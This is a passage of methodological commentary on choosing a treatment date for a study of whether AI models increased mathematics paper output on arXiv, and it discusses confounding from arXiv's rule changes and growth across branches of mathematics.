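There is no obvious treatment date. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is too early, and Nee and colleagues state that December 2022 "is not the treatment date" in their comparison. They stop fitting and start predicting in January 2026, which doesn't correspond to a particular model. Choosing a start date because papers surged after it creates time confounding, even if every laboratory released its models at random.

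arXiv also tightened its rules on who could submit papers in late 2025 and January 2026. If this kept out more papers in the donor subjects than in mathematics, it would have widened the gap at just that point.

Researchers could choose a better treatment date by using evidence other than the number of papers. For example, they could choose a fixed set of research-level problems and start the treatment when a publicly available model first solves half of them. They could also set different dates for different branches of mathematics and check whether papers increase first where AI becomes useful first.

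The existing data offer some support for this idea. Papers in combinatorics, where computers can check many results, rose by 57.4 per cent, the fastest growth of any large branch. But 29 of the 30 branches grew, and the number of author names with at least ten papers in eight months rose from 107 to 289. Papers becoming easier to write could explain both changes without any new ability to prove theorems. In that case, a date based on solving problems would be wrong.
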